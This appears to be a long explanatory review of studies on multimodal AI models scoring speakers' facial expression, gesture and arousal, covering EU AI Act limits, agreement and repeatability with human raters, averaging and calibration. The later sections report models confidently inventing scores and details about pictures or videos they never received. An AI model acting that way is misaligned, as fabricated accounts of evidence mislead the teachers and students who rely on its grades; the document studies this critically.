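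Hallmen and colleagues then tested eleven small open models with a different procedure. They asked about one emotion at a time ("Does this face express elation?") and recorded the probability that the model assigned to "yes", regardless of the answer it would have written. They ranked the portraits by this probability and converted the ranks to the experts' scale from 0 to 7. Average agreement with an individual expert rose from 0.425 with written answers to 0.553, which was higher than the agreement between two experts (0.468). The average of three experts agreed with the fourth at 0.563, and only one model did significantly better than that.

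About half of the improvement came from asking about each emotion separately, which a developer can do with any model. The other half required the probabilities, which not every service provides. On photographs of real people posing six expressions, the improvement shrank to three percentage points on average, and it became a small loss when Hallmen and colleagues left out the neutral faces. All the models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results do not show what GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would score.

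### Face, body or words

A model can give the right expression label without using the face. Saim, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Anatomy of a Feeling*, tested this by covering the faces in photographs of people in everyday settings. When the prompt simply asked for the emotion, Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 on one dataset fell from 0.306 to 0.169, so the model had relied heavily on the face. When a longer prompt asked it to describe the relevant body parts, F1 fell only from 0.345 to 0.315.

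The longer prompt made the model use either posture and gesture or the surroundings, but the experiment does not show which, because the prompt also asked about the scene. Internal attention was examined only in Llama 3.2, where it stayed on the region of the face even after a mask covered it.

People can often identify emotions from the body alone, and some models come fairly close. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on short clips of actors expressing emotions through gesture. Human viewers chose the intended emotion 77.1% of the time, compared with 60.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 64.7% for Gemini 2 Flash and 71.4% for Gemini 2 Pro.

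The average scores don't show how much accuracy differed between positive and negative gestures. Gemini 2 Pro classified 85.4% of positive gestures correctly, compared with 76.0% for human viewers, but only 58.8% of negative ones, compared with 77.0% for human viewers. If this carried over to presentations, a coaching tool would be better at noticing enthusiasm than distress. The evidence is thin because the set had only 14 positive and 20 negative gesture clips, and all three models are now old.

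Misleading words cause models to make more errors than misleading facial expressions or gestures do. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 620 clips in which the words suggest the wrong sentiment, such as a speaker saying sarcastically that "there's no place I would rather be than here". Three annotators confirmed that the full clip conveyed the opposite sentiment to the transcript. The models had to judge whether the speaker's sentiment was positive or negative. Without training on the task, they were right on 5.5% to 32.7% of the clips, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On 280 other clips, where the words gave the right answer and a facial expression or gesture was misleading, they scored 89.6% to 99.3%.

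The scores are low partly because Wang and colleagues kept a clip only if most of a panel of text-only models had misread its transcript, so any model that relies on the words was bound to do badly. This selection also means that a high score would not prove that a model reads faces, since a text-only model with all its answers reversed would get 94.4%.

In a more convincing comparison, three models judged the same clips first as silent video and then with the transcript added. Their accuracy fell by 46 to 53 percentage points, so the words overrode visual evidence that the models had been able to use. Ordinary talks contain much less sarcasm than these clips, and the models were small open ones with at most eight billion parameters. Still, a similar mismatch between face and words can occur in a student presentation, for example when a student smiles while describing a failed experiment.

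Larger models may differ in how added text affects them. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) reports that added text could make GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 worse at reading unusual images but could help Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark used general images, not faces. A cautious developer would score facial expression from silent video first and add the transcript only for items that depend on what the speaker says.

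### From the laboratory to parliament

Photographs and acted clips are easier to interpret than real speeches. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2026) measured the difference using speakers' emotional arousal, which is how animated or subdued they are, regardless of whether the emotion is positive or negative. Arousal shows in the voice, face and body together, so the study does not isolate facial expression, but arousal is close to what teachers mean by an energetic delivery.

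The laboratory recordings came from RAVDESS, in which 24 actors speak two bland sentences, such as "Kids are talking by the door", with different emotions at normal or strong intensity. Ten people had rated the intensity of each clip from 1 to 5. The parliamentary recordings were short excerpts from Question Time in the Canadian House of Commons. Licht converted the human arousal ratings for these excerpts to a scale from 1 to 9. The tests used 624 clips from the laboratory and 314 from parliament.

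The models received the video with its sound, a definition of arousal and zero, three or five rated examples. For most models, Licht calculated the score as an average of the numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of using the number the model wrote. A model that put 60% on 5 and 40% on 6 would score the clip 5.4.

The table gives each model's best correlation with the average human rating across the settings that Licht tried.

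| Model | Laboratory | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | 0.715 | 0.410 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | 0.704 | 0.412 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.690 | 0.432 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.671 | 0.456 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | 0.644 | 0.328 |
| TowerVideo 9B | 0.484 | 0.258 |

Every model did much worse in parliament than in the laboratory. The averaged human ratings were more reliable for parliament (0.83) than for the laboratory (0.74), so noise in the ratings does not explain the gap. The best correlation, corrected for that noise, was 0.83 in the laboratory and 0.50 in parliament. A reliability of 0.74 for the average of ten raters implies about 0.22 for one rater, so the best model in the laboratory tracked the underlying intensity far better than a single rater would.

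Average errors alone would not have revealed the failure. In parliament, the main models were typically off by 1.2 to 1.7 points on the nine-point scale, but the human ratings mostly lay between 4 and 6.5, so a model could achieve errors that small by giving scores near the middle.

Licht tested the most obvious explanation for why the scores fall, which is that other politicians and background noise interfere with the models' scoring. For 150 excerpts, he filtered the sound and turned everything except the speaker white. This did not consistently improve the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation fell from 0.490 to 0.480 with no examples and rose from 0.483 to 0.492 with three examples.

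Several other differences could matter. Actors who must convey an emotion in one sentence are likely to make it obvious, and they face the camera, whereas members of parliament often speak from their seats and turn away from it. Arousal also varies less across the parliamentary speeches, which lowers correlations.

The words may also be part of the problem. The actors all spoke the same two sentences, so the models could not infer intensity from the words. In a parliamentary speech, a model can follow the content instead of the voice and face. Its arousal ratings would then be less accurate, because when different people rated the arousal of the speeches from transcripts and from video, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.12. Licht did not test this explanation, but it fits the results of Wang and colleagues.

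*Sentiment.* Whether a speech is positive or negative is much easier to tell from the words, and human ratings from transcripts and from video correlated at 0.71. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sentiment scores correlated with the corresponding human ratings at 0.869 when it read transcripts but at 0.599 when it watched the videos, even though the videos contained the same words. Human raters also agreed less about the videos, but the model's drop was more than two and a half times as large.

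*Gender and age.* Licht found little or no difference between male and female actors in the laboratory. In parliament, all five main models matched human ratings less well for women than for men. This means the models were worse at telling an animated speech by a woman from a subdued one, not that they gave women lower scores. Accuracy also differed between age groups for every main model except Qwen 2.5 Omni.

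The age results suggest a bias in the models' scores. After adjustment for party, gender and whether the speaker was in government, human raters gave members aged 45 and over about 0.3 points less arousal than younger ones. Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave them almost 0.8 points less. The estimates are imprecise, but the other models also had larger age gaps than the human raters. An older lecturer could therefore get a lower mark for energy from a model than from an audience.

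The shape of a speaker's face, which practice cannot change, can also bias a score. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o picked the face that matched human stereotypes of competence in 88% of 600 trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. This bias is a particular risk for rubric items such as "appears confident", where human raters may share the stereotype.

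Errors about individuals can still cancel out in averages. Human raters scored opposition speakers 1.05 points higher than government speakers, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored them 1.04 points higher. A model might therefore be accurate enough to compare two large groups of talks but not to grade a single talk. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was the newest model Licht tested. Gemini 4 may do better, but the gap between the two kinds of recording is a reason to test it on real talks before trusting it.

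### Emotion inference under the EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about a person's face, voice and movements. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, also limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, so it does not cover sentiment analysis of written text.

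Recital 18 of the Act, which helps to interpret the definition, excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, gestures and movements, such as a frown, a smile, a hand movement or a raised voice. The exclusion does not apply if a system uses these cues to infer an emotion. Software may therefore report that a student smiled or crossed their arms, but not that the student was happy or defensive.

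Scoring visible gesture and posture is therefore probably outside the ban, as long as the score covers only what is visible. Many existing systems and rubrics go beyond that. The prompt in Harsh and colleagues' SapienAI system links crossed arms to defensiveness, and the Public Speaking Competence Rubric refers to confidence and nervous gestures. Nervousness is hard to describe as anything but an emotion, though confidence is less clearly one. Asking only how the speaker "appears" may not help, because commercial emotion recognition also works from appearances. A safer rubric would score how often the speaker looked at the audience, or whether the hands moved with the main points.

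The guidelines allow emotion recognition in some kinds of training. An educational institution may use it in role-play exercises, for example to train actors or teachers, if the results do not affect the trainee's evaluation or certification. Employers may use it for personal training if the results do not reach the human resources department and cannot influence appraisal or promotion. A private rehearsal tool could meet these conditions, but not if its results counted toward a grade. The guidelines are not binding, and the courts have the final say on interpretation.

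A grading system that avoids inferring emotion is still regulated. The Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes or employees' performance as high-risk, and requires risk management, documentation and human oversight for them. These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, without changing the ban on emotion inference. Schools and employers should check which date now applies to their system.

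## Overall delivery scores compared with human raters

A model's delivery scores can disagree with those of trained human raters, and they can change when the model scores the same recording again. Agreement and repeatability need separate tests because a model can have one without the other. In this invented example, a human panel and two models score four speakers, and each model scores every speaker twice.

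| Speaker | Human panel | Model X, both runs | Model Y, run 1 | Model Y, run 2 | Model Y, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Carla | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Dev | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

Model X gives each speaker the same score when run again, and its average score matches the panel's, but it ranks the speakers in the reverse of the panel's order. Model Y gives every speaker a different score on the second run, but when each speaker's two scores are averaged, the ranking matches the panel's.

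GPT-4o behaved like Model X when it labelled students' postures twice in the study by Whitehead and colleagues. Its two runs agreed much better with each other than with a human rater. Some researchers now measure both kinds of agreement in one study. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) does so for written clinical summaries.

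### Seventy student talks

*Educational Evaluation with MLLMs* has the most direct test of whether general-purpose models can score a presenter's nonverbal behaviour. Seventy computer science undergraduates each recorded a talk of about three minutes on a topic from an introductory course. After training on the grading scale, which runs from A (90 to 100 points) to E (below 60), three teaching assistants independently graded every talk. The rubric describes nonverbal performance mainly through eye contact and facial movement. On this criterion, the assistants' Fleiss kappa (kappa extended to more than two raters) was 0.704. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

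The researchers gave the same task to the free web versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Doubao 1.6 from ByteDance and Kimi 1.5 from Moonshot AI. They had planned to use a frame every five seconds, or about 36 per talk. But the web interfaces generally accepted only ten files at a time, so each model received the transcript and nine frames, without sound. The students' faces were small and near the edge of the picture.

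Each model graded all the talks twice, in separate sessions. The table shows how the nonverbal grades were distributed and how well each model's two rounds matched.

| Rater | Nonverbal grades | Weighted kappa between the two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistants | Mostly A and B, with over 70% B | – |
| GPT-4o | Mostly B and C, no A | Below 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Spread from A to D | Below 0.2 |
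| Doubao 1.6 | Mostly B and C, no A | Below 0.2 |
| Kimi 1.5 | Nearly all B | Below 0.4 |

The researchers conclude that the models show "good consistency with human evaluations". They base this on how often the grades were identical and on the remaining grades nearly always differing by one, but neither is good evidence of consistency in scoring nonverbal performance.

A program that always answers B would match the teaching assistants' grades on more than 70% of the talks. It would also be within one grade on every talk they gave an A, B or C, which is probably almost all of them. This leaves a model little room to do better. For example, if the assistants gave 15 As, 50 Bs and 5 Cs, which fits the published description, the program would match 71% of the grades. With that distribution, a Fleiss kappa of 0.704 implies that two trained assistants gave the same grade about 87% of the time,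 only 16 percentage points more than the program's match rate.

Kimi's agreement could vary even less. If it gave 65 Bs and 5 Cs, its exact agreement with the assistants must be between 64% (kappa −0.08) and 79% (kappa 0.35). The minimum would occur if all five Cs went to students the assistants gave a B. An agreement rate of 70% for Kimi would be barely above the 67% expected by chance.

The other models were stricter than the assistants. The researchers attribute this to difficulty with subtle facial expressions and to the small faces in the pictures. This is plausible, because a grader who cannot make out a smile or where someone is looking has little reason to give an A. If so, the low grades are partly due to how the students set up their cameras, and a better model would have the same problem with the same nine pictures.

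### When a model grades the talks again

A low retest kappa can mean different things for different models. If Doubao split its grades evenly between B and C in both rounds, a kappa of 0.2 would mean that 28 of the 70 students received a different grade the second time. Doubao's actual kappa was below 0.2, so with an even split more than 28 students would have changed grade. Gemini used four grades, so some of its changes may have been larger than one grade.

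Kimi's low value may reflect the kappa paradox. If Kimi gave five Cs in each round but to different students, 60 of the 70 students would keep their grade, yet the grades would be useless for finding the weakest speakers.

Poor repeatability also limits agreement. If the random errors of the model and the human raters are unrelated, then

highest possible correlation = √(repeatability of the model × reliability of the human scores)

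Kappa is only a rough substitute for these reliabilities, but it gives an idea of how high the correlations could be. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a kappa of 0.704 for one assistant corresponds to about 0.88 for three together. A model with a retest value of 0.2 could correlate with the three assistants' combined grades at 0.42 at most, and one with a value of 0.4 at 0.59 at most. Gemini and Doubao were below 0.2, so a single round from either model cannot have ranked the students' nonverbal performance well, whatever its rate of identical grades.

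The models also had to justify their grades. Two of the dataset's creators rated samples of these justifications for reasonableness on a five-point scale. The average ratings were mostly below 4 for nonverbal performance and above 4 for the format and content of the students' essays. Even the nonverbal justifications were therefore fairly convincing, although many of them probably supported a grade that the same model changed in the other round.

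All four models are now old, and GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 may give steadier grades. Someone repeating the experiment today could also send far more than nine frames through an API.

### Grading a whole class in one session

The models graded the students one after another in the same session, with the earlier talks still in the conversation. The researchers did this to imitate a teacher who remembers the rest of the class and grades students relative to one another, but it makes the scores harder to interpret.

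The model may rate an average speaker lower after three lively speakers than after three dull ones. Its own earlier grades are also in the conversation, and a long run of Bs could make another B more likely, which might partly explain why Kimi gave so few other grades. By the seventieth student, the session contained 69 earlier talks and 621 frames, and a chat product may shorten or drop older material to make room. The model may therefore have graded the first and last students by quite different standards.

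The design also affects the retest. If both rounds used the same order, any advantage from a student's position in that order would recur and make the model look more repeatable than it was. A different order would make it look less repeatable. In either case, the retest compares two long sessions rather than 70 independent pairs of grades.

Scoring each talk in a new session avoids these problems but removes the comparison with classmates that the researchers wanted. Including the same few example talks in every request would give the model a common reference for all students. To find out how much order matters, a researcher could grade the class in several shuffled orders and check whether students score higher after weak speakers.

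### One model and two prompts

The wording of the prompt can change scores more than the differences between students do. In *Automated scoring of student videos in medical education*, Kıyak, Bulut and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 139 videos of medical students presenting on evidence-based medicine. An experienced teacher had scored the same videos on a 12-item, 95-point rubric. The model scored them once with the rubric alone and once with a prompt to act as a critical expert.

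| Scorer | Mean out of 95 | Standard deviation | Difference from the expert's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 62.0 | 13.6 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, rubric only | 87.7 | 8.0 | 25.7 too high |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, critical prompt | 53.5 | 10.4 | 8.5 too low |

These totals are not scores for nonverbal behaviour. The abstract does not state how many of the 12 items concern delivery, and those it mentions (keywords, referencing, appraisal and synthesis) are about content. Still, a delivery score from the same kind of model could be just as sensitive to the prompt.

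The two prompts produced average scores 34 points apart. In the expert's scores, a student one standard deviation above the average is 27 points ahead of a student one standard deviation below it. A school that changed the prompt between terms could therefore see marks shift by more than the usual gap between a good student and a weak one, even if the students performed just as well as before.

With the rubric alone, the average score was about seven points below the maximum, which left little room to distinguish good presentations from excellent ones. The rubric-only prompt came closer to the expert's scores on mechanical items such as keywords and referencing. The critical prompt produced especially harsh scores for appraisal and synthesis.

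The averages do not show whether the model ranked the students as the expert did. The comparison also depends on one expert at one institution. Another teacher might have been eight points stricter, so the critical prompt may not have been too harsh. A difference of 25.7 points is much harder to explain by variation between teachers. Kıyak and colleagues also left out 152 of the 291 submissions because of missing consent or problems with the slides or files. If those students differed from the rest, the averages for the full class could be different.

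### Models as judges of animated speakers

Researchers who build software to animate speaking characters need to know whether the gestures look right. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so several groups have tested multimodal models as judges. In 2026 these tests produced some of the most detailed comparisons between human judgments of gesture quality and those of models given video.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Interaction with Speech, Expressions and Gestures*, compared seven animation systems, including three versions of their own, on the same 138 clips of 20 seconds. Of these, 67 tested whether the character behaved appropriately while speaking and listening, for example by nodding at the right moment, and the other 71 tested whether a gesture conveyed the intended meaning. Two people rated every clip from every system. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Seed 2.0 Lite, a ByteDance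 model, scored each clip twice from video at five frames a second.

The table gives the correlations, first across individual clips and then across the average scores of the seven systems.

| Comparison | Conversation, clips | Conversation, systems | Meaning, clips | Meaning, systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Gemini with Seed | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
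| Average of both models with average of both people | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

The models' scores seem to match human ratings well when averaged by system, but rather poorly for individual clips. Each system's average covers 67 or 71 clips, so most of the errors on individual clips cancel out. Some systems were also much worse than others, which made them easier to tell apart. The system-level correlation of 0.85 is still uncertain because it is based on only seven systems, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.98.

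Grading a student's talk is like judging a single clip, because each student usually gives only one talk. Disagreement between the human raters does not explain the low correlations for clips. The average of the two raters has a reliability of about 0.78 for conversational behaviour, so an ideal judge could have reached a correlation of 0.88, while the models reached 0.40. Wang and colleagues suggest that better video understanding, with less hallucination, would help. The models are better suited to comparing two ways of teaching presentation skills, with 70 talks for each, because the errors about individual students would partly cancel.

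The models also misranked whole systems. People rated a system called ConvoFusion worst of the seven for conversational behaviour, while the models put it fourth. People preferred the full version of Wang and colleagues' system to a simpler one, but the models preferred the simpler one. A high correlation across systems can therefore hide errors about which of two similar systems is better.

The task differs from scoring presentations in ways that probably made it easier. With each animation, the models received a video of how a real person had moved at that moment in the conversation, and the human raters used the same video as the standard for a score of 5. A student's talk has no such reference video. The clips were also short, human reviewers had chosen them because the original speaker's behaviour was clear, and the prompt indicated which moment to examine. Two other differences may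 have made the task harder. Models may have had less exposure to animated figures than to film, and the clips gave them less material to judge than a student's talk does.

Milkin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation*, used a model in a more limited role. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the gestures in animated versions of moments when a real speaker had made a meaningful gesture. The score is the share of these moments that Gemini did not label as a mere beat. Across 60 animated sequences, the score had a correlation of 0.39 both with people's ratings of how well the gestures matched the content of the speech and with their ratings of timing.

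A simple statistic did much better than the Gemini score. It measures how much of the variety of real human movement appears in the animations, without using a language model or the meaning of the words. It correlated at 0.70 with the ratings for content and 0.73 with those for timing. The formula for the Gemini score may explain part of its weakness. Only beats count against a figure, so one that never moved would get a perfect score if Gemini labelled every moment "none". The result is therefore a better test of this formula than of Gemini's ability to judge gestures.

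The human ratings in this study also show a risk in designing rubrics with separate criteria. Participants rated timing and content separately, but the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.97 across the animated sequences, possibly because participants formed one overall impression and used it for both questions. A model trained on such ratings could not learn to distinguish timing from content.

### Averaging several runs

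The researchers who ran the 70-student study suggest averaging several scores from the same model, or scores from different models. How much this helps depends on the kind of error. A model may be too strict with everyone, it may misjudge particular students in the same way every time, and its scores may vary at random between runs. If *b* is the average strictness error, *s* the standard deviation of the stable errors about individuals and *σ* the standard deviation of the random variation, then the average of *k* runs has

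mean squared error = b² + s² + σ² / k

Only the last term shrinks as the number of runs grows. Suppose a model is half a grade too strict on average, its stable errors about individuals have a standard deviation of half a grade, and its random variation has a standard deviation of 0.6 grades. The typical errors, as root mean squared errors in grades, would be:

| Procedure | Without correcting the strictness | After correcting the strictness |
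|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Average of unlimited runs | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Averaging each student's scores over ten runs removes nearly all the random variation between runs. More runs would change the average little, but it can still be wrong because averaging doesn't remove errors the model makes consistently.

Averaging several runs is worthwhile when repeatability is as poor as in the 70-student study. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a model with a retest reliability of 0.4 needs six runs for its average to reach a reliability of 0.8, and one with 0.2 needs sixteen. Each run needs a new session, because a model asked repeatedly in the same conversation has its earlier answers in its context and may repeat them. If a service reports the probability of each possible score, the weighted average that Licht used for emotional arousal can provide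 some of the same benefit in one run.

Another suggested remedy is to remove the randomness, but this makes the scores repeatable without making them more accurate. Many services have a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words, and at zero it will usually give the same answer to the same input. If a student would have received a B in six runs out of ten and a C in the other four, a temperature of zero hides that uncertainty, and a small change in the prompt could still turn the B into a C.

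The results for animated speakers suggest that different models share many of their mistakes, which therefore would not cancel out when their scores are combined. For conversational behaviour, Gemini and Seed correlated with each other at 0.55 across clips, but each correlated with an individual human rater at only about 0.31 on average. Evidently, both models' scores reflected something the human raters did not count, or both failed to reflect the same things.

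Based on the published correlations, averaging Gemini's and Seed's scores would raise the correlation with one human rater from 0.31 to about 0.36. Adding an unlimited number of models, each as similar to these two as they are to each other, would raise it only to about 0.42. The two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.63. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.40 for the combined scores, but about half of the rise from 0.31 comes from averaging the two human raters' scores, which makes the human ratings less noisy but doesn't improve the models.

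### Giving the model example recordings

Giving the model an example recording for each level of the rubric should help it score with the right strictness, because the examples show what a 2 or a 4 looks like. They might also help it detect the right behaviour. Teachers train human raters in much the same way.

The evidence is mixed, and some of it concerns the voice. *AEQ-Bench* (2026) tested models as judges of vocal delivery in AI systems' spoken replies, using prompts that included sample recordings of different levels of delivery. GPT-4o's audio version agreed with human raters 88.7% of the time, close to the rate at which people agreed with each other. Among the better systems, however, people preferred the voices of Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models to GPT's, while the model judges ranked GPT's higher. Since the judges included Qwen models, bias toward a model's own family can't fully explain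 this difference. The sample recordings may have helped the judges tell good delivery from bad without helping them predict what people like best.

Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash three rated examples barely changed its correlation with human ratings of emotional arousal on 150 of the parliamentary excerpts that Licht used. The examples did not help it rank the speeches, though they may have brought its scores closer to the human scale.

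Examples can also mislead the model. If the only example of a 4 is a tall man who paces around the stage, the model may mark down a student who stands still and gestures well. Using several different examples for each level reduces this risk. Developers should not test the model on any of these examples.

### Calibrating the scores

Calibration adjusts a model's scores using a set of recordings that people have also scored. The simplest method subtracts the average difference between the model's scores and the human scores. For the medical videos with the rubric-only prompt, this would take 25.7 points off every score. Kıyak and colleagues suggested calibration but did not test it, so the following figures only show what it could achieve.

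Subtracting 25.7 points from each of the model's scores gives it the same average as the expert. The remaining errors depend on how well the model ranks the students. If its scores correlated with the expert's at 0.5, the typical error after the correction would be about 12 points out of 95, only slightly less than the 13.6 points that would result from giving every student the average score of 62.

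Also stretching the model's scores until they are as spread out as the expert's would make the two sets of marks look more alike, but it would make the scores less accurate. With a correlation of 0.5, the typical error would rise to 13.6 points, the same as giving everyone the average, because stretching the scores also stretches their errors. Neither correction changes the order of the students, so a model that ranks them badly will still do so after calibration, even though its marks look more believable.

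Calibration also needs enough human scores. If the differences between model and human scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, 20 human-scored talks give the average difference only to within about plus or minus five or six points. Eighty talks would halve that uncertainty. Each rubric item needs its own correction because Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors varied between items, and a single correction to the total could leave some items too high and others too low. The human scores should also come from more than one rater, or the corrected scores will reflect one teacher's strictness.

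The correction applies only to the prompt, model and type of recording used to calculate it. Subtracting 25.7 points from the scores that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave with the critical prompt would lower the average from 53.5 to 27.8, less than half the expert's average. An update to a chat product could also make the correction wrong, even if the prompt stays the same. A school can detect this by keeping a small set of human-scored talks and having the model score them again before each round of grading.

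## Scores for behaviour the model did not see

Averaging and calibration can improve a delivery score only if the score depends on the recording. But a model can score a gesture that was not in its input or that it failed to recognise, and its explanation may look just like one based on the video.

### One comment, four failures

Suppose a student presents a budget proposal and a model responds, "Crossed arms make the speaker seem defensive. 2 out of 4." Any of these failures could have produced this response.

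| Failure | What the student did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The video never arrived | Gestured freely throughout | The upload failed, and the model had only the rubric and a transcript in which the student answers critics of the budget |
| The cue fell between frames or was too small | Uncrossed their arms for a one-second gesture at each main point | All nine frames came from moments between the gestures |
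| The cue was visible but misread | Held a sheet of notes against their chest | The model mistook the position of the forearms for crossed arms |
| The cue was read correctly but given an unsupported meaning | Kept their arms crossed because the room was cold | The model was right about the arms, but nothing in the recording showed defensiveness |

The comment can be identical in each case because the model writes text that suits the request. It can take the vocabulary from the rubric and the topic from the transcript. Its training data probably included many written evaluations, so it can also imitate their usual style. It can therefore write a sentence about crossed arms as easily without a clear picture as with one.

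A teacher can't tell from the comment alone which failure occurred, and the failures need different fixes. A missing video has to be sent again, and a missed gesture needs more or larger frames. Neither fix will help if the model misreads clear pictures or the rubric leads it to guess about feelings.

### Confident answers about missing pictures

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford have studied missing pictures in most detail. *Mirage* (2026) distinguishes a mirage, in which the whole picture is missing, from an ordinary hallucination, in which the model adds a wrong detail when describing a real picture.

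Researchers wrote 200 questions about pictures in 20 categories, from X-rays to paintings and crowds, and sent them without the pictures to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered confidently more than 60% of the time. Asked about a missing crowd photograph, Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people. Asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, each giving anatomical details that fit its answer.

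GPT-5 classified an answer as a mirage unless the answer mentioned a missing picture or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate therefore directly measures how often answers lacked such a warning. It measures invented detail only indirectly, though the published examples contain plenty of it.

Asadi and colleagues then added the kind of instruction common in model evaluations: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Although there was no visual evidence, most of the models now answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time. A teacher who tells a model to score only what is visible in the video may therefore make an invented score more likely if the upload has failed.

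Models were also less likely to notice that a picture was missing when the prompt mentioned an attachment. Models in chat products noticed a missing picture more often than the same models did through the API, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed that advantage. A grading script that names each video file in its prompt could have the same effect.

The invented content can also be biased. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing the images, 200 times for each kind. Overall, it diagnosed disease more often than it reported normal findings. They did not test feedback on talks, where invented comments might tend toward praise or stock criticisms such as too little eye contact.

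### Correct answers without the pictures

An answer based on a mirage can still be correct. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 the questions from six established benchmarks, once with the pictures and once without. The mirage score is the share of accuracy that remains:

mirage score = accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures × 100%

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. Two of the six benchmarks, Video-MME and Video-MMMU, use video, and the models normally receive up to 50 frames per video for them.

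These percentages are inflated because the formula does not subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. If a model scored 70% on it with the pictures and 50% without them by guessing, its mirage score would be 71%. On MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, GPT-5.1 was right 47.9% of the time without pictures and 76.0% with them, for a mirage score of 63%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both accuracies lowers that score to 45%.

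Asadi and colleagues also state that every model's accuracy without the pictures was higher than the gain from adding them. Their published counts for Gemini 3 Pro do not quite fit this. On a microscopy benchmark, it answered 32% of the questions correctly without pictures and 69% with them, so the pictures added 37 percentage points, slightly more than half of its total accuracy. The other two models with published counts depended less on the pictures.

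A model can find the right option from the wording of the question, general knowledge or patterns in how a benchmark's questions are written. To test how well a model could do with only such clues, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. A text-only model trained on a school's old transcripts and grades could also learn which topics and phrases tend to accompany high marks for gesture, and write matching comments about the speaker's hands.

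Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks of still pictures, but left out the pictures. On all three, the model was less accurate when they told it that the picture had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason than when they left the picture out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell in 23 of 30 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

Asadi and colleagues think the request to guess makes the model cautious, so it reasons only from the obvious clues in the question. Without that request, it answers as if the picture were there and also draws on patterns it learned from similar questions. Gemini 3 Pro's results support this, because it became more accurate without pictures when the prompt named the benchmark. But they inferred the explanation from the scores and did not examine the model's internal processing. The request to write down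 a reason may also have contributed to the drop. If their explanation is right, asking a model to guess gesture scores from a transcript will underestimate how well it can do so when nobody mentions that the video is missing.

The Stanford study did not test presentation scoring. Its video questions have definite answers and are usually multiple choice, whereas a delivery score is a judgement on a scale. The study's percentages therefore don't measure how often a model would invent a posture score. Asadi and colleagues claim only that a high benchmark score doesn't prove a model used the pictures, not that models never use them.

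### Blank pictures and wrong pictures

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) later found similar rates in more models. In *Detect Before You Leap*, they tested 14 models on 19,004 examples, and mirage rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%. They also built a separate program that measures how well the picture matches the question and withholds the answer if the match is poor. This reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%.

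Such a program would probably catch a black screen in place of a student's talk. It is less likely to catch a video of the wrong student, because that also shows a person presenting. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports the same weakness in a model trained to refuse when the evidence is missing. After training, blank pictures no longer produced mirages. The remaining mirages came from real pictures of the right kind that were not the one the question was about. The training also made the model refuse some questions it should have answered.

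The paper also suggests that models answer questions about missing or mismatched pictures because ordinary training data pair each question with the right picture. Models therefore learn to answer every question about a picture and get no practice in handling these cases.

### Inside the model

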